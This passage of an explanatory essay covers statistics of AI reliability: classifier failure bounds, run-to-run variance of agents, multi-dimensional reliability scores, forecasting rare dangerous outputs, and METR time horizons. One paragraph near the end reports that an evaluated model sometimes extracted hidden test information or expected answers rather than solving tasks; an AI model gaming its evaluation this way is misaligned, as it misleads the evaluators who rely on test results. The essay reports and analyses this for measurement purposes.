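The last three terms are the probability that at least one limit is wrong, and the formula assumes that the classifier always fails in that case. Bloomfield and colleagues' worst-case formula treats an expert's doubt the same way. Günther and Liggesmeyer choose the γ and η that make the bound smallest. They acknowledge that the bound is approximate, because they calculate it from the observed scores, whereas the derivation requires an average over all possible samples. In simulations with normally distributed scores, the bound was below the true failure probability in about 0.0006 per cent of cases.

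They then applied the method to 683 breast tumour samples, using half for training and half for testing. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, whose score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The last row of the table comes from a separate calculation that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It replaces the normal fit with a binomial limit based on the number of wrong labels, and adds the probability that this limit is wrong.

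| | Benign samples | Malignant samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the test | 10 of 222 (4.5%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| Estimate from the normal fit | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Bound from the normal fit | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Bound from the number of wrong labels | 9.8% | 6.4% |

The normal fit gave a lower bound than counting did only for the benign class. A statistical test rejected normality, the method's main assumption, for the benign scores, and Günther and Liggesmeyer say that the bound for that class is unreliable. The test did not reject normality for the malignant scores.

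Passing a normality test is also weak evidence about the tail. Suppose 99 per cent of malignant samples have normal scores with a mean three standard deviations above zero, and the other 1 per cent are a rare type whose scores centre on zero. The true failure probability is about 0.63 per cent. A test set of 120 malignant samples has a 30 per cent chance of including none of the rare type. If it includes none, the scores would probably pass the normality test, and the fitted normal distribution would give a failure probability of about 0.13 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. Günther and Liggesmeyer do not specify how close to normal the scores have to be.

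### Two agents with the same success rate

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. The taxiing network always gives the same output for the same image, but most language models choose each word partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set this randomness to zero where the models allowed it, and results still varied between runs. They give rounding differences and changes in server load as possible causes. A tester can therefore measure how often an agent succeeds on a particular task.

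Suppose agent C succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while agent D always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Probability, for randomly chosen tasks | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| Ten runs of the same task all succeed | 35% | 90% |
| At least one of ten runs of the same task succeeds | Almost 100% | 90% |
| One run on each of ten different tasks succeeds every time | 35% | 35% |
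| Two runs of the same task give different results | 18% | 0% |

Agent D suits a company that wants to automate one task, because the company can test D on that task first and then rely on the result. Agent C is better if someone can recognise a correct answer and let the agent try again after a failure.

If a tester runs each task only once, they cannot tell the two agents apart, however many tasks there are, because each result has a 0.9 probability of success for both. Two runs per task are enough to tell them apart, because C sometimes succeeds and fails on the same task and D never does. With 20 tasks run twice each, the tester has a 98 per cent chance of seeing C do this at least once.

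If p is the success probability on a task, and p varies between tasks, the law of total variance divides the variance of a single result into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{result})=\underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{between runs of a task}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{between tasks}}$$

The total variance is 0.09 for both agents, all of it between runs for C and between tasks for D. The distribution of p also gives the probability that k runs of a random task all succeed, which is the average of pᵏ.

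Developers have begun to report results of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. The average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if the model always fails on the other questions, to about 91 per cent, if every question is equally hard for it.

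Real agents fall between C and D. The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even six successes out of six are weak evidence about any one task, because the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on the success probability is only 61 per cent.

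### Repeated runs and new tasks

Rerunning the same tasks does not always make the estimated success rate more precise. Suppose a tester runs 100 randomly chosen tasks five times each. C's 500 results are independent, so the standard error of its success rate is √(0.09/500), or 1.3 percentage points. D gives the same result all five times on each task, so the tester has only 100 independent results and the standard error is 3 points.

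*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov explains, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a broader population of similar questions. For D, one run of each task gives the benchmark accuracy exactly but estimates the generalized accuracy with a standard error of 3 points. According to NIST, evaluators often average the scores for all questions without making clear which accuracy they mean.

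The report compares such averages with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple model of this type, the success probability pᵢ on question i satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+b_i$$

where μ sets the agent's general level and bᵢ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, makes each question easier or harder. If τ is zero, every question has the same success probability, as for C. If τ is very large and μ is 1.28 times τ, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1 and 90 per cent of them are close to 1, as for D. Keller and colleagues use their models to estimate the difficulty of each question and to divide the variance into its sources.

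NIST's case for these models depends on their being well specified. They would fit badly if an agent almost always succeeded on 99 per cent of questions but never on the other 1 per cent, because a normal distribution of difficulty has no separate group of impossible questions. Component B's rare large errors made a normal distribution fit badly in the same way.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

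Rabanser and colleagues replace the single success rate with twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent's results, actions and costs stay the same between runs. Robustness is how much of the success rate remains after a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

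To measure how consistent results are, they average (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the fraction of a task's runs that succeed. Using the true probabilities of success, C scores 0.64 and D scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. The score tends to be too high when there are few runs per task. With five runs per task, C's expected score is 0.71, and an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

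D could also be more predictable. If it could detect the tasks it cannot do, it could assign a confidence of 0 to its answers on those tasks and 1 to the rest, and every score would be correct. The best C could do is assign 0.9 to every answer, which would be well calibrated but would not help a user decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. To test robustness, they reworded each instruction in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

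Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. Agents coped well with failed tools but often did worse after a harmless rewording. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving successful runs a higher confidence than failed ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

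The overall score in these results is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. They also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results.

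### Forecasting rare outputs

A failure too rare to appear in a test may still occur among the billions of prompts a language model receives in use. If 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, so there could still be millions of dangerous answers in use.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring the probability p that each prompt produces a dangerous output. For a specific text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words, even if the model never produces the text. Measuring p distinguishes a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous output from one with a 1 in a billion chance, much as the size of an error distinguishes a near miss from an accurate estimate.

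They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the proportion of prompts above it. This applies extreme-value theory and assumes an exponential tail, the case described earlier with a shape of zero. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the most dangerous prompt by the same factor.

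Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically has a p of 1 in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a forecast exponent of −2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about 1 in 460, and −1.78 for 100,000, or about 1 in 60.

Small risks from many prompts can also add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous output, using each of them once gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one dangerous output.

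The main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

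The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent were wrong by an average factor of more than 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02. With only ten scores in each fit, the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 in 75 per cent of cases. In all the experiments, the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecasts. They note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and the method does not cover this.

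### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. It fits a curve to the results that gives the success probability for a task of length t:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent probability of success, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five.

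If the 50 per cent horizon were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.84, and the curve would give the following horizons. The last three are extrapolations that METR does not report.

| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 71 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

If the 50 per cent horizon were 32 hours and the 80 per cent horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99 per cent horizon would be less than a minute. An agent with a longer 50 per cent horizon is therefore not necessarily more reliable on short tasks.

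The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and faulty tasks would have a large effect on the estimate. If 2 per cent of the short tasks were impossible because of a fault, even a perfect agent could not reach 99 per cent.

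METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. That suite had only 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

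### Where the comparison with measurement error breaks down

A tester who measures distances can check the reference instrument against a better one. An agent's runs are often graded by an answer key, a program or another language model, and grading mistakes can look like the agent's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24. If the answer key is wrong, a task that the agent can do looks like one it always fails. If a grader misjudged 5 per cent of runs at random, two runs by the perfectly consistent agent D would appear to differ on 9.5 per cent of tasks.

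An agent can also exploit the grader. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the estimated rate of progress by less than 10 per cent.

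Benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of real use. Developers tend to choose tasks that a program can grade, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on such benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

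Data from real use have a different problem, because users choose which tasks to give an agent. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. If staff gave the agents harder work, the overall success rate could stay level even while the agents got better at every kind of task.

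Severity is the hardest property to measure. An engineer needs a function to convert a distance error in metres to harm, but can at least start from a number, whereas a wrong refund and a leaked medical record have no common unit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as commonly heavy-tailed, with most harmless and a few catastrophic. An overall measure of severity therefore depends strongly on how much weight the worst failures get.

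Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Tasks without a violation get a weight of zero, and the safety score is 1 minus the average weight over all tasks. An agent with low-severity violations on 4 per cent of tasks and one with high-severity violations on 1 per cent both score 0.99. If a high-severity violation were 100 times as bad as a low-severity one, instead of four times, the second agent would do 25 times as much harm as the first.
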